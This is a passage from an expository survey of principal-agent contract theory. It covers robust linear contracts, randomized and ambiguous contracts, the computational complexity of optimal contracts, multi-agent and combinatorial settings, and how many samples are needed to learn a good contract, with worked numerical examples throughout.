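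Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify assuming linear pay for convenience when the principal knows every action the agent can take, because the robust share generally differs from the best linear share in that case.

### Why a linear contract gives the best guarantee

Carroll shows that the principal can replace any contract with a linear one without lowering her guarantee. A contract can be drawn as a graph with output on the horizontal axis and the payment for each outcome on the vertical axis.

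1. Every action corresponds to a point showing its average output and average pay. The point must lie inside the shape made by stretching a string around the plotted payments. The agent will only choose points at least as high as U, his best payoff from the known actions.
2. Of the points he might choose, the worst for the principal is on the left edge of the shape, at height U.
3. Draw a straight line that touches the shape at that point and has the whole shape on or below it. A contract that follows the line pays at least as much as the old one for every outcome, so the agent's payoff from the known actions is still at least U.
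4. Along the line, the principal's profit rises with the agent's pay. Since he still gets at least U, she still makes at least as much as at the old worst point.
5. If the line gives the agent something for zero output, she can drop that fixed payment. He makes the same choice and she saves money.

Suppose a contract pays the agent 3 for a result of 7 and nothing otherwise. The principal always keeps at least 4/3 of what she pays, and the agent's best payoff from the known actions is 0.5, so her guarantee is 4/3 · 0.5 ≈ 0.67. Replacing this contract with the line through its payments for 0 and 7 gives the agent a 3/7 share of every result. The principal still keeps 4/3 of what she pays, but the agent now also earns something for a result of 1. This raises his best payoff from the known actions to 5/7 and her guarantee to 0.95. The best share, 0.58, raises the guarantee to 1.07.

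If the agent chooses an action the principal has never thought of, she knows only that it leaves him at least U. Linear pay ties her profit to his pay, so this lower bound on his payoff also gives her a minimum profit.

The result depends on the floor on payments. If the principal could charge the agent, she could sell him the project in the example for 4 and be sure of 4 whatever else he could do. The result still holds if the agent must earn some minimum payoff after his costs. The model does not suit jobs in which the agent might gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing the output, because there may then be no contract that guarantees the principal anything.

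### Are the worst cases too pessimistic?

In the worst case, the agent produces output without effort, which is rarely plausible. Carroll shows that the principal's guarantee is the same if the agent has at most one action she doesn't know about, so she need not imagine a vast range of new actions. That action could be almost anything, though, and the theorem can fail if she is sure that it closely resembles the known ones.

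The principal may also know a minimum cost for each level of average output. Carroll proves that a linear contract is still best in this case, provided that the minimum cost is a convex function of output. Suppose that producing e on average costs at least e²/20. In the running example, the best share to offer the agent is then 0.6, and the principal's guarantee rises from 1.07 to 1.60. The worst case is now an action that produces 4 on average and costs 0.8, only slightly less than ordinary effort.

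If the minimum cost also depends on how variable output is, the best contract may include a term in the square of output. Carroll shows more generally that pay should be linear in the quantities whose averages determine the minimum cost.

A principal who will guess at probabilities might prefer another contract. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to have no other actions or to have the one that is worst for her under whichever contract she offers. Paying 3 for a result of 7 would then bring her 2.08 on average, compared with 1.80 from a share of 0.58. The robust contract makes most sense when she has no basis for such a guess. Carroll also suggests a looser interpretation, in which people who cannot fully describe their situation settle for a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models of it.

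### Drawing the share at random

Carroll's theorem compares only contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that she can usually raise her guarantee by choosing randomly between two shares and telling the agent the result before he acts.

In the example, the worst unknown action when the agent's share is 0.58 takes no effort and produces about 2.54. The worst action at a share of 0.48 would produce less, but an agent who had both actions would choose the more productive one at either share, since neither takes effort. If the principal tosses a coin between the two shares, the worst-case output is therefore still about 2.54, and half the time she pays the agent a smaller share of it. This raises her guarantee from 1.07 to 1.20.

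Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, found the best lottery. Let u(α) be the agent's best payoff from the known actions at a share of α, and let α* be the share at which

u(α)/(−ln(1 − α))

is highest. The principal draws a share between 0 and α*, with each share's probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α). If the agent can idle at no cost, her guarantee follows in three steps.

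1. At a share of α she keeps 1 − α of the output, and the density of that share is proportional to 1/(1 − α). The two factors cancel, so her average profit is the area under the curve of average output from 0 to α*, divided by −ln(1 − α*).
2. A slightly higher share raises the agent's payoff at a rate equal to the average output he is producing. The area is therefore his payoff at α*, since he gets nothing at a share of zero.
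3. That payoff is at least u(α*), whatever other actions he has. Her profit is therefore at least u(α*)/(−ln(1 − α*)).

Peng and Tang also construct a set of actions for which no contract of any kind earns more than the lottery guarantees. In the running example, α* is about 0.70 and the guarantee is 1.83, compared with 1.07 for the best fixed share. The lottery's advantage over the best fixed share can be arbitrarily large. If the principal knows only one productive action and it costs 90 percent of what it produces, the lottery guarantees nearly eight times as much.

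The lottery's drawback is that the principal still makes only 1.83 on average if the agent has no unknown actions, while a fixed share of 0.58 would bring her 2.54. About a quarter of the time, the lottery gives the agent a share below 1/4, at which he idles if he has only the known actions.

The agent still ends up with a linear contract when the principal randomizes. In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove that the principal can replace each contract in any lottery over finitely many contracts with a linear one, keeping the same probabilities, without lowering her guaranteed payoff. They also show that letting the agent choose from a random menu of contracts does not help. Carroll had shown this for non-random menus but left the random case open.

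A lottery protects the principal if the agent's options are settled before the draw, as when they depend on his skills and equipment. If he looks for new ways to earn money after he sees his contract, she has to plan for the worst action under the share she has drawn, so a lottery has no advantage and Carroll's fixed share is best.

### Known averages, unknown probabilities

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues study a principal who knows the possible outcomes and each action's cost and average output, but not how likely each action is to produce each outcome. Linear pay lets her predict what the agent will do. If he receives a share α of output, an action that produces R on average earns him αR on average, whatever the probabilities.

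They prove that no other contract has a higher guarantee in this setting either. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a shorter argument for the main step. It starts with a line through any contract's payments for the lowest and highest outcomes. The principal can't rule out that only those two outcomes ever occur. In that case, the contract pays the same as the line, so it does no better than a contract that follows the line. The line's average payments depend only on the average outcomes, so its profit is the same whichever probabilities produce those averages. If the line slopes upwards, the principal can drop any fixed payment, which leaves a linear contract. If it slopes downwards, it gives the agent no reason to work, and she does at least as well by paying nothing.

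In the running example, paying 3 for a 7 leaves the principal 3.5 if she has the probabilities right. But the averages, 4 for ordinary effort and 6 for hard work, would be the same if ordinary effort produced a 7 four times in seven, hard work produced one six times in seven, and both produced a 0 otherwise. The agent would then choose ordinary effort, and the principal would keep 2.29. Giving the agent 1/4 or 1/2 of the output guarantees the principal 3. Not knowing the probabilities lowers her best guarantee from 3.5 to 3, a much smaller drop than the one to 1.07 when she doesn't know all the actions.

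In their survey, Dütting and colleagues note that this proof and Carroll's follow the same pattern. Both show that for any contract, there is a situation in which it does no better than some linear contract is guaranteed to do in every situation. The two results can also be combined, because Carroll's guarantee for a given share uses only the costs and average outputs of the known actions, so it still holds if the principal is also unsure of the probabilities of their outputs.

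Zuo extends the result to an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, each with its own measure. The principal knows the average of each measure for every combination of efforts, but nothing else about the probabilities. With several measures, there is no single lowest and highest outcome to draw a line through, so the proof uses a different method.

1. For each combination of efforts, find the highest average pay the agent could receive under any probabilities with the right averages.
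2. Find the efforts for which this amount exceeds their cost by the most.
3. At that point, a flat plane can touch the graph of highest average pay from above while its slopes equal the agent's marginal costs. A contract that follows the plane therefore leads him to choose those efforts.
4. Suppose that with those efforts, the only results that occur are ones for which the old contract pays as much as the plane. The agent then chooses the same efforts under the old contract and receives the same pay, so the old contract is no better for the principal.

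The robust contract pays a constant rate for each measure, but the theorem doesn't give the rates. The principal still has to set them with the conflicts between tasks in mind.

### Errors that average out

Linear pay is also insensitive to some measurement errors. Suppose the readings are unbiased, so that for each true outcome the average reading equals that outcome. If Eⱼₛ is again the chance of reading s when the outcome is j, this means

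Σₛ Eⱼₛ · s = rⱼ for every outcome j.

An agent who takes action i and gets a share α of the reading then expects to receive

α Σⱼ qᵢⱼ Σₛ Eⱼₛ · s = α Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ = αRᵢ,

the same as if the measure were exact. If he is risk-neutral, he makes the same choice and the principal makes the same average profit. She does not need to know how large the errors are, and Carroll's guarantee still holds. A risk-averse agent would need extra pay for the added risk, and linear pay reduces that cost only slowly as data accumulate.

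Suppose a bookkeeper is equally likely to record half the true value or one and a half times it, so that a 7 is recorded as 3.5 or 10.5. With a half share, the agent still earns 3 on average for hard work. But he would receive a bonus of 3 for a reading of at least 7 only half as often as before. The principal could double the bonus to compensate, but only if she knew about the errors.

The careless bookkeeper of the earlier sections makes biased errors, because he can only misread a 1 as something higher and a 7 as something lower. With an error rate of e, the average reading stays at 4 after ordinary effort but falls from 6 to 6 − 4e after hard work. The agent therefore needs a share of 1/(2 − 4e) to work hard, instead of 1/2.

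If every reading is too high by the same amount, the agent earns more but his incentives don't change. If every reading is 10 percent too low, a half share gives the agent only 0.45 of the true result. He then switches to ordinary effort, and the principal keeps 2.2 instead of 3. If she knew the bias, she could correct for it by raising the share. Zuo similarly notes that his theorem requires the principal to know the average reading for each level of effort, but the average need not be correct.

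The result can also fail when payments have a floor, even if the errors are unbiased. Suppose each reading is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, and the agent gets half the reading but never less than zero.

| Action | Average pay without a floor | Average pay with a floor | Agent's payoff with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary effort | 2 | 2.38 | 1.38 |
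| Hard work | 3 | 3.13 | 1.13 |

The floor protects the agent from low readings while he still benefits from high ones. This helps him most when he produces little, so he now prefers ordinary effort, and the principal's profit falls from 3 to 1.63.

Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, study what the principal should do when there is a limit to how far bad luck can reduce output. Output is effort plus a random shock, which the agent sees before he chooses his effort. For instance, a contractor may learn of delays that his client cannot observe. The principal knows that the shock averages zero and cannot fall below some level, but it has no upper limit.

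The principal could avoid negative payments by paying the agent a share of output above its lowest possible value. The agent would then make the same effort whatever the shock, but she would be paying him for output that required no effort. She would spend less by paying nothing up to some level of output above that minimum, and a constant share of any output beyond it.

Suppose effort of x costs x²/2 and the shock is never below −0.2. The best linear contract pays the agent 40 percent of output above −0.2 and guarantees the principal 0.16. Paying 80 percent of output above 0.2 instead makes the agent work twice as hard and doubles the guarantee to 0.32. Carroll and Meng prove that no contract guarantees more. If the shock also has an upper limit, a contract that induces the same effort after every shock is no longer best. If the shock has no limit in either direction, the principal cannot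 guarantee herself any profit.

### Keeping the agent guessing

In a robust contract, the agent knows exactly how the principal will pay him, although she is uncertain about the environment. An ambiguous contract leaves the agent uncertain instead, because the principal, who knows the environment, names several payment rules without telling him which one applies. Paul Dütting, Michal Feldman, Daniel Peretz and Larry Samuelson analysed such contracts in *Ambiguous Contracts* (2024), assuming that the agent judges each action by whichever rule would pay him least for it.

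The running example shows how this can help when the principal uses the measure that always rules out, at random, one of the two outcomes that did not happen. With an ordinary contract, she had to pay 6 when the measure ruled out a 1 and 5 when it ruled out a 0, so hard work cost her 5 on average. Now suppose she says she will make only one of these payments, without saying which.

| Action | Average pay if she pays 6 when the measure rules out a 1 | Average pay if she pays 5 when it rules out a 0 | Lower pay minus cost |
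|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary effort | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard work | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent considers idling, he worries that the second rule will apply, and if he considers ordinary effort, he worries about the first. Hard work is therefore as good for him as any other choice, and it costs the principal only 2.5. Both rules cost her the same when he works hard, so she has no reason to favour one, and he cannot guess which she will use.

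The scheme depends on the agent's pessimism. If he thought the two rules equally likely, he would expect 1.5 from idling and only 0.5 from hard work. Even a pessimist can protect himself by choosing at random between idling, with probability one quarter, and ordinary effort, which gives him an expected payoff of about 1.13 under either rule.

The principal gains nothing by leaving the share in a linear contract ambiguous, because the agent would assume he would get the lowest possible share whatever he did. In other cases, the best ambiguous contract may need many payment rules, so *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) studies how well the principal can do with only a few.

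## Computing an optimal contract

A principal who knows the table of probabilities must still work out which payments to offer. A computer can do this quickly for a few hundred actions and outcomes. The problem becomes hard when each action or outcome is a combination of many smaller ones, or when several agents work together.

### One linear program for each action

Grossman and Hart's method finds the cheapest way to induce each action and then compares the actions. If the agent is risk-neutral, finding the cheapest payments is a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities.

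Take hard work in the running example, and let t₀, t₁ and t₇ be the payments for outcomes of 0, 1 and 7. The program is to minimize

⅙t₁ + ⅚t₇

subject to

- (⅙t₁ + ⅚t₇) − 2 ≥ (½t₁ + ½t₇) − 1, so that the agent does not prefer ordinary effort,
- (⅙t₁ + ⅚t₇) − 2 ≥ t₀, so that he does not prefer idling, and
- t₀, t₁, t₇ ≥ 0.

The solution is the contract found earlier, which pays 3 when the result is 7 and costs 2.5 on average. The programs for ordinary effort and idling give costs of 1 and 0, so the principal compares profits of 3.5, 3 and 0.

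Every linear program has a dual, a second program that puts a price on each constraint of the first. If the programs have solutions, their values are equal. With λ₁ as the price of the constraint on idling and λ₂ as the price of the constraint on ordinary effort, the dual is to maximize

2λ₁ + λ₂

subject to

- ⅙λ₁ − ⅓λ₂ ≤ ⅙, from the outcome of 1,
- ⅚λ₁ + ⅓λ₂ ≤ ⅚, from the outcome of 7, and
- λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0.

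The solution is λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 2.5, which again gives 2.5. Multiplying the constraint on ordinary effort by 2.5 and rearranging gives ⅙t₁ + ⅚t₇ ≥ 2.5 + t₁. Since t₁ cannot be negative, expected pay must be at least 2.5, so no contract can be cheaper. Because λ₂ = 2.5, if hard work cost the agent 0.1 more, his expected pay would have to rise by 0.25. The constraint on idling has a price of zero because he already strictly prefers hard work to idling.

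If pay depends on a noisy measure, the principal replaces the outcome probabilities q with the reading probabilities qE. The program then has one payment for each reading and the same number of incentive constraints as before. Noise changes the optimal contract but doesn't make it harder to compute.

Some actions cannot be induced by any contract. Dütting and colleagues use the dual to derive a test that Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz published in 1991: an action can be induced unless a mix of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost to the agent.

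For example, suppose the agent could also do steady work, which produces a 1 a third of the time and a 7 otherwise. Choosing between ordinary effort and hard work by a coin toss gives the same probabilities at an average cost of 1.5. If steady work costs 1.6, its welfare is 3.4, which is higher than that of ordinary effort. But under any contract, the agent's average payoff from ordinary effort and hard work is 0.1 higher than his payoff from steady work, so he prefers at least one of them to steady work. With a noisy measure, the test applies to the readings. This is why no contract could induce hard work when the bookkeeper's error rate was ½.

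The computed contract may be hard to explain. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, gives an example with four actions and outcomes of 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The best contract pays about 0.15 for a 4.9, 3.93 for a 5, 2.04 for a 5.1 and nothing for a 5.2. Only the most costly action can produce a 5.2, and the principal doesn't want that action because it costs 0.2 more than the next most costly one and adds only 0.1 to output.

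### How much linear pay can lose

A linear contract is easier to find and to explain. If the agent gets a share α of the outcome, action i is worth αRᵢ − cᵢ to him. As α rises, he switches to actions with higher rewards, and the shares at which he switches are called critical shares. Between them, raising α costs the principal money without changing his action, so she only has to compare the critical shares. In the running example these are 1/4 and 1/2, and both leave her with 3 instead of 3.5.

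Dütting and colleagues prove that when the agent has n possible actions, the best linear contract earns the principal at least 1/n of what the best contract overall earns.

1. Suppose the agent switches from action i − 1 to action i at a share of αᵢ. He is indifferent at that share, so cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ = αᵢ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁).
2. The switch therefore raises welfare by (1 − αᵢ)(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁).
3. This is at most (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ, which is the principal's profit at that share.
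4. The highest possible welfare is the welfare of the costless action, which she can have for nothing, plus all these increases. It is therefore no more than the sum of at most n profits, so the largest of them is at least 1/n of it. No contract can earn her more than the highest possible welfare.

The following family of examples shows that the loss can be this large. For a small number ε, action i brings in Rᵢ = 1/εⁱ⁻¹ and costs cᵢ = Rᵢ − i + ε(i − 1). With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the figures are:

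| Action | Reward | Cost | Welfare | Share needed | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

The principal earns 1 at every critical share. But if each action always produces its own reward, she can earn 3.7 by paying 996.3 for a result of 1,000 and nothing for any other result. As ε shrinks, her profit from this kind of contract approaches n, while her profit from linear pay stays at 1.

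Losses this large require a very wide range of rewards and costs. If the highest average reward is H times the lowest, linear pay loses at most a factor proportional to log H. The same bound holds when H is the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. For example, with ε = ½ and 11 actions, rewards range from 1 to 1,024, and the best contract earns six times as much as linear pay. Limiting the number of outcomes does not bound the loss in this way, since the loss can be arbitrarily large with as few as three outcomes.

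These are worst cases. In the running example, the theorem allows the principal to lose up to two thirds of the best profit, but with linear pay she loses 14 percent. Dütting and colleagues show that even the best contract whose payments never fall as results improve, linear or not, can lose a factor of n − 1.

### Outcomes with many parts

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists generally consider such algorithms efficient. Solving one linear program for each action takes polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

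The linear programs are efficient relative to the size of the full table of outcomes, but that table can be far larger than the description of the problem. Suppose an agent sells 30 products, and each level of effort gives each product some chance of being sold, independently of the others. Thirty probabilities describe the effect of each level of effort, but an outcome is the set of products sold, and there are more than a billion possible sets. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, study problems of this kind.

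With n actions, some optimal contract pays for at most n − 1 of the sets, so the contract can be short, but finding the right sets can be hard. With two actions, the principal should pay for the set that is the strongest evidence of the action she wants. Because sales are independent, she can build this set product by product, including each product that the intended action makes more likely to sell. With three actions, she must compare the intended action with a mix of the other two. Sales are not independent under the mix, so she can no longer decide product by product, and the problem is NP-hard.

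Computing a contract becomes easier if the agent will accept an action that is slightly worse for him than his best choice. Suppose he follows the principal's recommendation whenever it leaves him at most δ worse off than his best choice would, with rewards scaled so that no action brings in more than 1 on average. For any fixed number of actions, Dütting and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a contract at least as profitable as the best one the principal could offer an agent who always makes his best choice. Its running time is polynomial in the number of products and in 1/δ. They suggest that an agent might accept a slightly worse action out of goodwill, or because working out his best choice is too much trouble.

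In the running example, without scaling, an agent willing to give up 0.1 works hard for a payment of 2.7 instead of 3, which raises the principal's profit from 3.5 to 3.75.

If she doesn't want to rely on his goodwill, she can turn the contract into an ordinary one by giving him a small share, s, of the profit it leaves her.

1. The agent might now choose a different action from the recommended one. Under the old contract, that action was at most δ better for him.
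2. If it lowered the principal's old profit by more than δ/s, his share of the lost profit would exceed δ and he would not choose it.
3. The old profit, Π, therefore falls to no less than Π − δ/s, and she keeps a fraction 1 − s of it. With s = √δ, this leaves her at least (1 − √δ)(Π − √δ).

For example, if δ is 0.0001 and the old profit is 0.5, she gives the agent a 1 percent share and keeps at least 0.485.

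Dütting and colleagues prove that when the number of actions can grow as well, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit. Even if the agent is willing to give up as much as δ to take the action the principal wants, for δ up to 1/400 it is still NP-hard to guarantee more than 65 percent of the best profit attainable without that goodwill.

The proof converts 3SAT, a logic problem, into a contract problem. In 3SAT, variables can be true or false, and each clause in a list requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true" or "B is false". The problem is to decide whether all the clauses can hold at once. In the contract problem, each variable becomes a product and each clause becomes an action. A set of products sold represents the assignment in which those variables are true and the rest are false. The action for a clause never produces an assignment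 that satisfies that clause. The principal wants the agent to take a different action, which produces every set of products with equal probability.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, only the action she wants can produce the matching set, so she can pay for that set alone and get the first-best. If every assignment leaves nearly an eighth of the clauses unsatisfied, the unwanted actions produce each set almost as often, on average, as the wanted one does. No set is strong evidence of the wanted action, and she earns much less. Computing a nearly optimal contract is therefore at least as hard as telling these two kinds of puzzle apart, which is NP-hard.

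The contract in this proof would be useless in practice. With 30 variables, it would pay the agent about a billion times his cost, with a probability of roughly one in a billion.

Linear pay avoids the difficulty because it depends only on average rewards, and the average reward from 30 products is a sum of 30 terms. Dütting and colleagues also show that if the agent will give up some fixed δ, a linear contract can guarantee a fraction of the first-best that depends on δ but not on the number of actions.

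### An agent who chooses slightly wrong

An agent's mistakes can hurt the principal. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent may take any action that is less than δ worse for him than his best one. The principal plans for whichever of these actions is worst for her.

In the running example, suppose δ is 0.1. To be sure of hard work, the principal has to make it at least 0.1 better for the agent than ordinary effort, so she pays 3.3 for a 7 and keeps 3.25. If δ is 0.4, securing hard work would leave her 2.5, so she does better to aim for ordinary effort, which leaves her 2.6.

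Bacchiocchi and colleagues show how to compute the best contract in polynomial time.

1. The algorithm tries every pair of actions as the agent's best action and the worst action he might take instead.
2. Every other action must then be either at least δ worse for the agent than his best action, or no worse for the principal than the worst one.
3. With n actions, these either-or conditions could be combined in 2ⁿ ways. But an action's welfare is the sum of the two parties' payoffs, so it determines which condition is easier to meet. Below some level of welfare, it is enough to require that the action be unattractive to the agent. Above that level, it is enough to require that it be acceptable to the principal.
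4. After sorting the actions by welfare, the algorithm only has to try n + 1 positions for this level. Each one gives a linear program.

This requires solving 36 linear programs when there are three actions and about a million when there are 100. The result is surprising because the same kind of caution makes similar problems NP-hard. One example is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

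With rewards scaled to at most 1, the principal loses at most 2√δ − δ through this caution, compared with the best ordinary contract. She can stay within this bound by giving the agent a share √δ of her profit, as in the conversion above.

### Many actions to combine

So far the agent has chosen one action from a list. But a job often consists of many tasks, and the agent decides which to do. With 30 tasks he has more than a billion combinations, so solving one linear program for each is impractical.

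*Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) studies a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success, f(S), depends on the set S of actions the agent takes, and the cost of S is the sum of the costs of its actions. Failure is worth nothing to the principal, so she should pay only for success. Any such contract gives the agent a share of the reward, and the best share is a critical one, meaning a share at which the agent's choice of actions changes.

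In their example there are three actions:

| Actions taken | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 alone | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Adding other actions to action 3 does not help. The agent takes one of the cheap actions when his share reaches 1/3, both at 1/2, and action 3 at 1. If success is worth 1, the principal's expected payoffs at these shares are 0.2, 0.25 and 0, so she should offer half.

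The example has diminishing returns. Action 2 adds 0.3 to the chance of success by itself, 0.2 if the agent is already taking action 1, and nothing if he is already taking action 3. A function is submodular if taking more actions never increases the amount that another action adds.

Gross substitutes, a stricter condition, requires that when some actions become more expensive, the agent has no reason to drop an action whose cost has not changed. The example violates it. Suppose action 3 costs 0.31 and the agent gets the whole reward. He then takes actions 1 and 2. If the cost of action 1 rises to 0.15, he switches to action 3 and also drops action 2, whose cost has not changed. The condition holds if each action adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, or if only the best of the actions he tries counts.

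Under gross substitutes, there are at most n(n + 1)/2 critical shares for n actions. At each one, the agent either adds an action or replaces one with a more expensive action. If the actions are ranked from 1 to n by cost, each change raises the sum of the ranks of the actions he takes, and this sum cannot exceed 1 + 2 + … + n. The agent's best response is also easy to find by repeatedly adding the action that gains him the most. The principal can therefore compute the best contract in polynomial time.

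*Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023) lists three requirements for this approach: few critical shares, an efficient way to find the agent's best response, and an efficient way to find the next critical share. Submodular functions can fail to meet the first two. Dütting and colleagues construct a submodular function with 2ⁿ − 1 critical shares and prove that finding the best contract for submodular functions is NP-hard.

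For example, suppose three actions add 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 to the chance of success, up to a maximum of 1, and each costs the agent 1 percent of what it adds. No combination adds up to exactly 1. With a 1 percent share, the agent reaches 0.9. To get him to 1, the principal has to offer 2 percent, because the agent has to take actions that add up to 1.1, which wastes some effort. If the second action added 0.4 instead of 0.5, two of the actions would add up to exactly 1, and a 1 percent share would be enough. Anyone who can compute the best share can therefore tell whether some of the numbers add up to a given total, which is NP-hard with many numbers.

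If the principal can work out how the agent responds to any given share, she can still get close to the best contract. To come within 1 percent, she tries shares that leave her 99 percent, 99 percent of that, and so on. One of these leaves her between 99 and 100 percent of the fraction she keeps under the best contract. The agent's share is then at least as large as under the best contract, so the chance of success is no lower. If the probabilities and costs have 30 binary digits, she needs to try about 2,070 shares.

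The agent's best response can be NP-hard to find. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the best profit when the chance of success is a submodular function of the agent's set of actions and she can only look up that chance for one set at a time. The model assumes that the agent always finds his best response, which is doubtful when no efficient method exists.

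### Teams

When several agents work on the same project, the principal has to decide which of them to pay. *When Contracts Get Complex* (2024) traces the computational study of this problem to 2006 work by Moshe Babaioff, Michal Feldman and Noam Nisan. In the simplest version, each agent either works or doesn't. If agent i's work costs him cᵢ and adds mᵢ to the team's chance of success, he needs a share of cᵢ/mᵢ. An agent who adds little therefore needs a large share, because his work barely changes his chance of being paid.

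For example, suppose success is worth 1 to the principal, and each of two agents can work at a cost of 0.05. One agent alone succeeds half the time, and both together succeed 60 percent of the time. To get both to work, the principal has to promise each of them half the reward, because each raises the chance of success by only 0.1 when the other is working. That would leave her nothing, so she pays only one agent and keeps 0.45 on average, even though the second agent's work would add 0.1 to the expected reward at a cost of 0.05.

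Finding the best team is NP-hard even when each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, but an efficient algorithm can then get as close to the best profit as the principal likes. When the chance of success is a submodular function of the team, an algorithm in *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) guarantees a fixed fraction of the best profit. Michal Feldman's survey, *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), explains the main idea, which is to put a price on each agent. Let f* be the best team's chance of success.

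1. The shares cᵢ/mᵢ in the best team add up to at most 1, and the contributions mᵢ add up to at most f*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots √cᵢ add up to at most √f*.
2. Give each agent a price of pᵢ = ½√(cᵢf*), and choose the team with the highest chance of success minus prices. The best team's prices add up to at most f*/2, so the chosen team succeeds with a probability of at least f*/2.
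3. Each agent in the chosen team adds at least his price, since otherwise the algorithm would have left him out. The share he needs is therefore at most cᵢ/pᵢ, which equals 4pᵢ/f*.
4. The prices add up to at most the team's chance of success, so the shares add up to at most 4/f* times that chance. Removing agents until the team's chance of success is about f*/8 brings the total share down to at most 1/2. Because returns diminish, the remaining agents' contributions do not shrink.

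The principal keeps about f*/16 in this sketch. The full proof also includes the option of hiring a single agent, in case one agent matters much more than the others.

These guarantees can be weak. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) extends the result to agents who each choose among many actions, but one step of the proof may lose a factor of more than 1,000. The algorithms may do much better on typical problems. In the simplest version of the problem, with submodular functions, no polynomial-time algorithm that looks up one set at a time can guarantee more than 70 percent of the best profit, unless P = NP.

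Earlier proofs of hardness relied on teams that could grow without limit. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can be hard with only two agents. It defines a critical contract as the smallest shares that make a given set of actions an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only his own actions. Any one of three things can make the problem hard by itself: there may be many critical contracts, they may be hard to find, or the same contract may have many equilibria.

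Suppose two contractors build roads, and a road has value only if it joins places that are not already connected. This is an example of gross substitutes. The table compares it with other cases.

| How the actions combine | Number of critical contracts | Finding them | Finding the best equilibrium | Finding the best contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads of equal value | Small | Easy | Easy | Easy |
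| Roads of different values | Small | Easy | Hard | Hard, but a fixed fraction is possible |
| Some other gross substitutes | Small | Hard | Easy | Hard, but a fixed fraction is possible |
| Actions that reinforce each other | Can be very large | Easy, relative to their number | Easy | No fraction can be guaranteed |

When the roads differ in value, the contractors could settle on many networks under the same contract, and finding the best one is hard. With other gross substitutes, paying one agent more can make the other drop some of his actions. The best contract may then work only at one exact pair of shares, which a search could easily miss.

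Actions that reinforce each other are easy to handle with one agent. He only adds actions as his share rises, so there are at most as many critical shares as actions. With two agents, the principal can also move part of the reward from one to the other without changing the total. One agent then adds actions while the other drops them, and the number of different combinations can be very large.

A weaker condition than diminishing returns requires only that two sets of actions together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve separately. Under this condition, Ezra and colleagues guarantee a fraction of the best profit proportional to 1/√n for n agents, and no efficient algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their method considers either a single agent or a group of about √n agents with equal shares. With 100 agents, it would divide them into groups of 10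 and offer each member of one group 1/40 of the reward, leaving three quarters for the principal.

### Learning from results

All these algorithms take the probabilities and costs as input. A principal who doesn't know them may be able to learn from experience. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a brand that uses an AI agent to create a marketing campaign. Providers usually charge by the amount of text processed or by subscription, but the brand could pay according to profit or audience engagement instead. The researchers note that such agents can have vast and changing sets of possible actions.

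One way to learn a good contract is to run a pilot study. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) gives the example of a music platform setting a royalty rate. The platform studies a random sample of musicians, who differ in their costs and talents. Høgsgaard assumes it learns enough to calculate what it would have earned from the sample at any rate. It then chooses the rate that would have earned the most.

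With rewards scaled to at most 1, the chosen rate comes within ε of the best possible average profit with probability at least 1 − η if the sample size is at least a constant times

ln(1/η)/ε².

The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes. Earlier bounds contained an extra term that grew with the number of actions or with the accuracy required. Høgsgaard's bound has the same form as the bound for estimating the profit from a single rate, even though the estimates must be accurate for every rate at once. This is possible because a higher share never reduces a musician's expected output, which limits how far off the platform's estimates can be across different rates.

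The bound describes how the sample has to grow, but it isn't practical for choosing a sample size. With the theorem's constant, coming within 0.05 with 95 percent probability would take about 12 million musicians, while a standard inequality gives about 740 for a single rate. Høgsgaard did not try to make the constant small.

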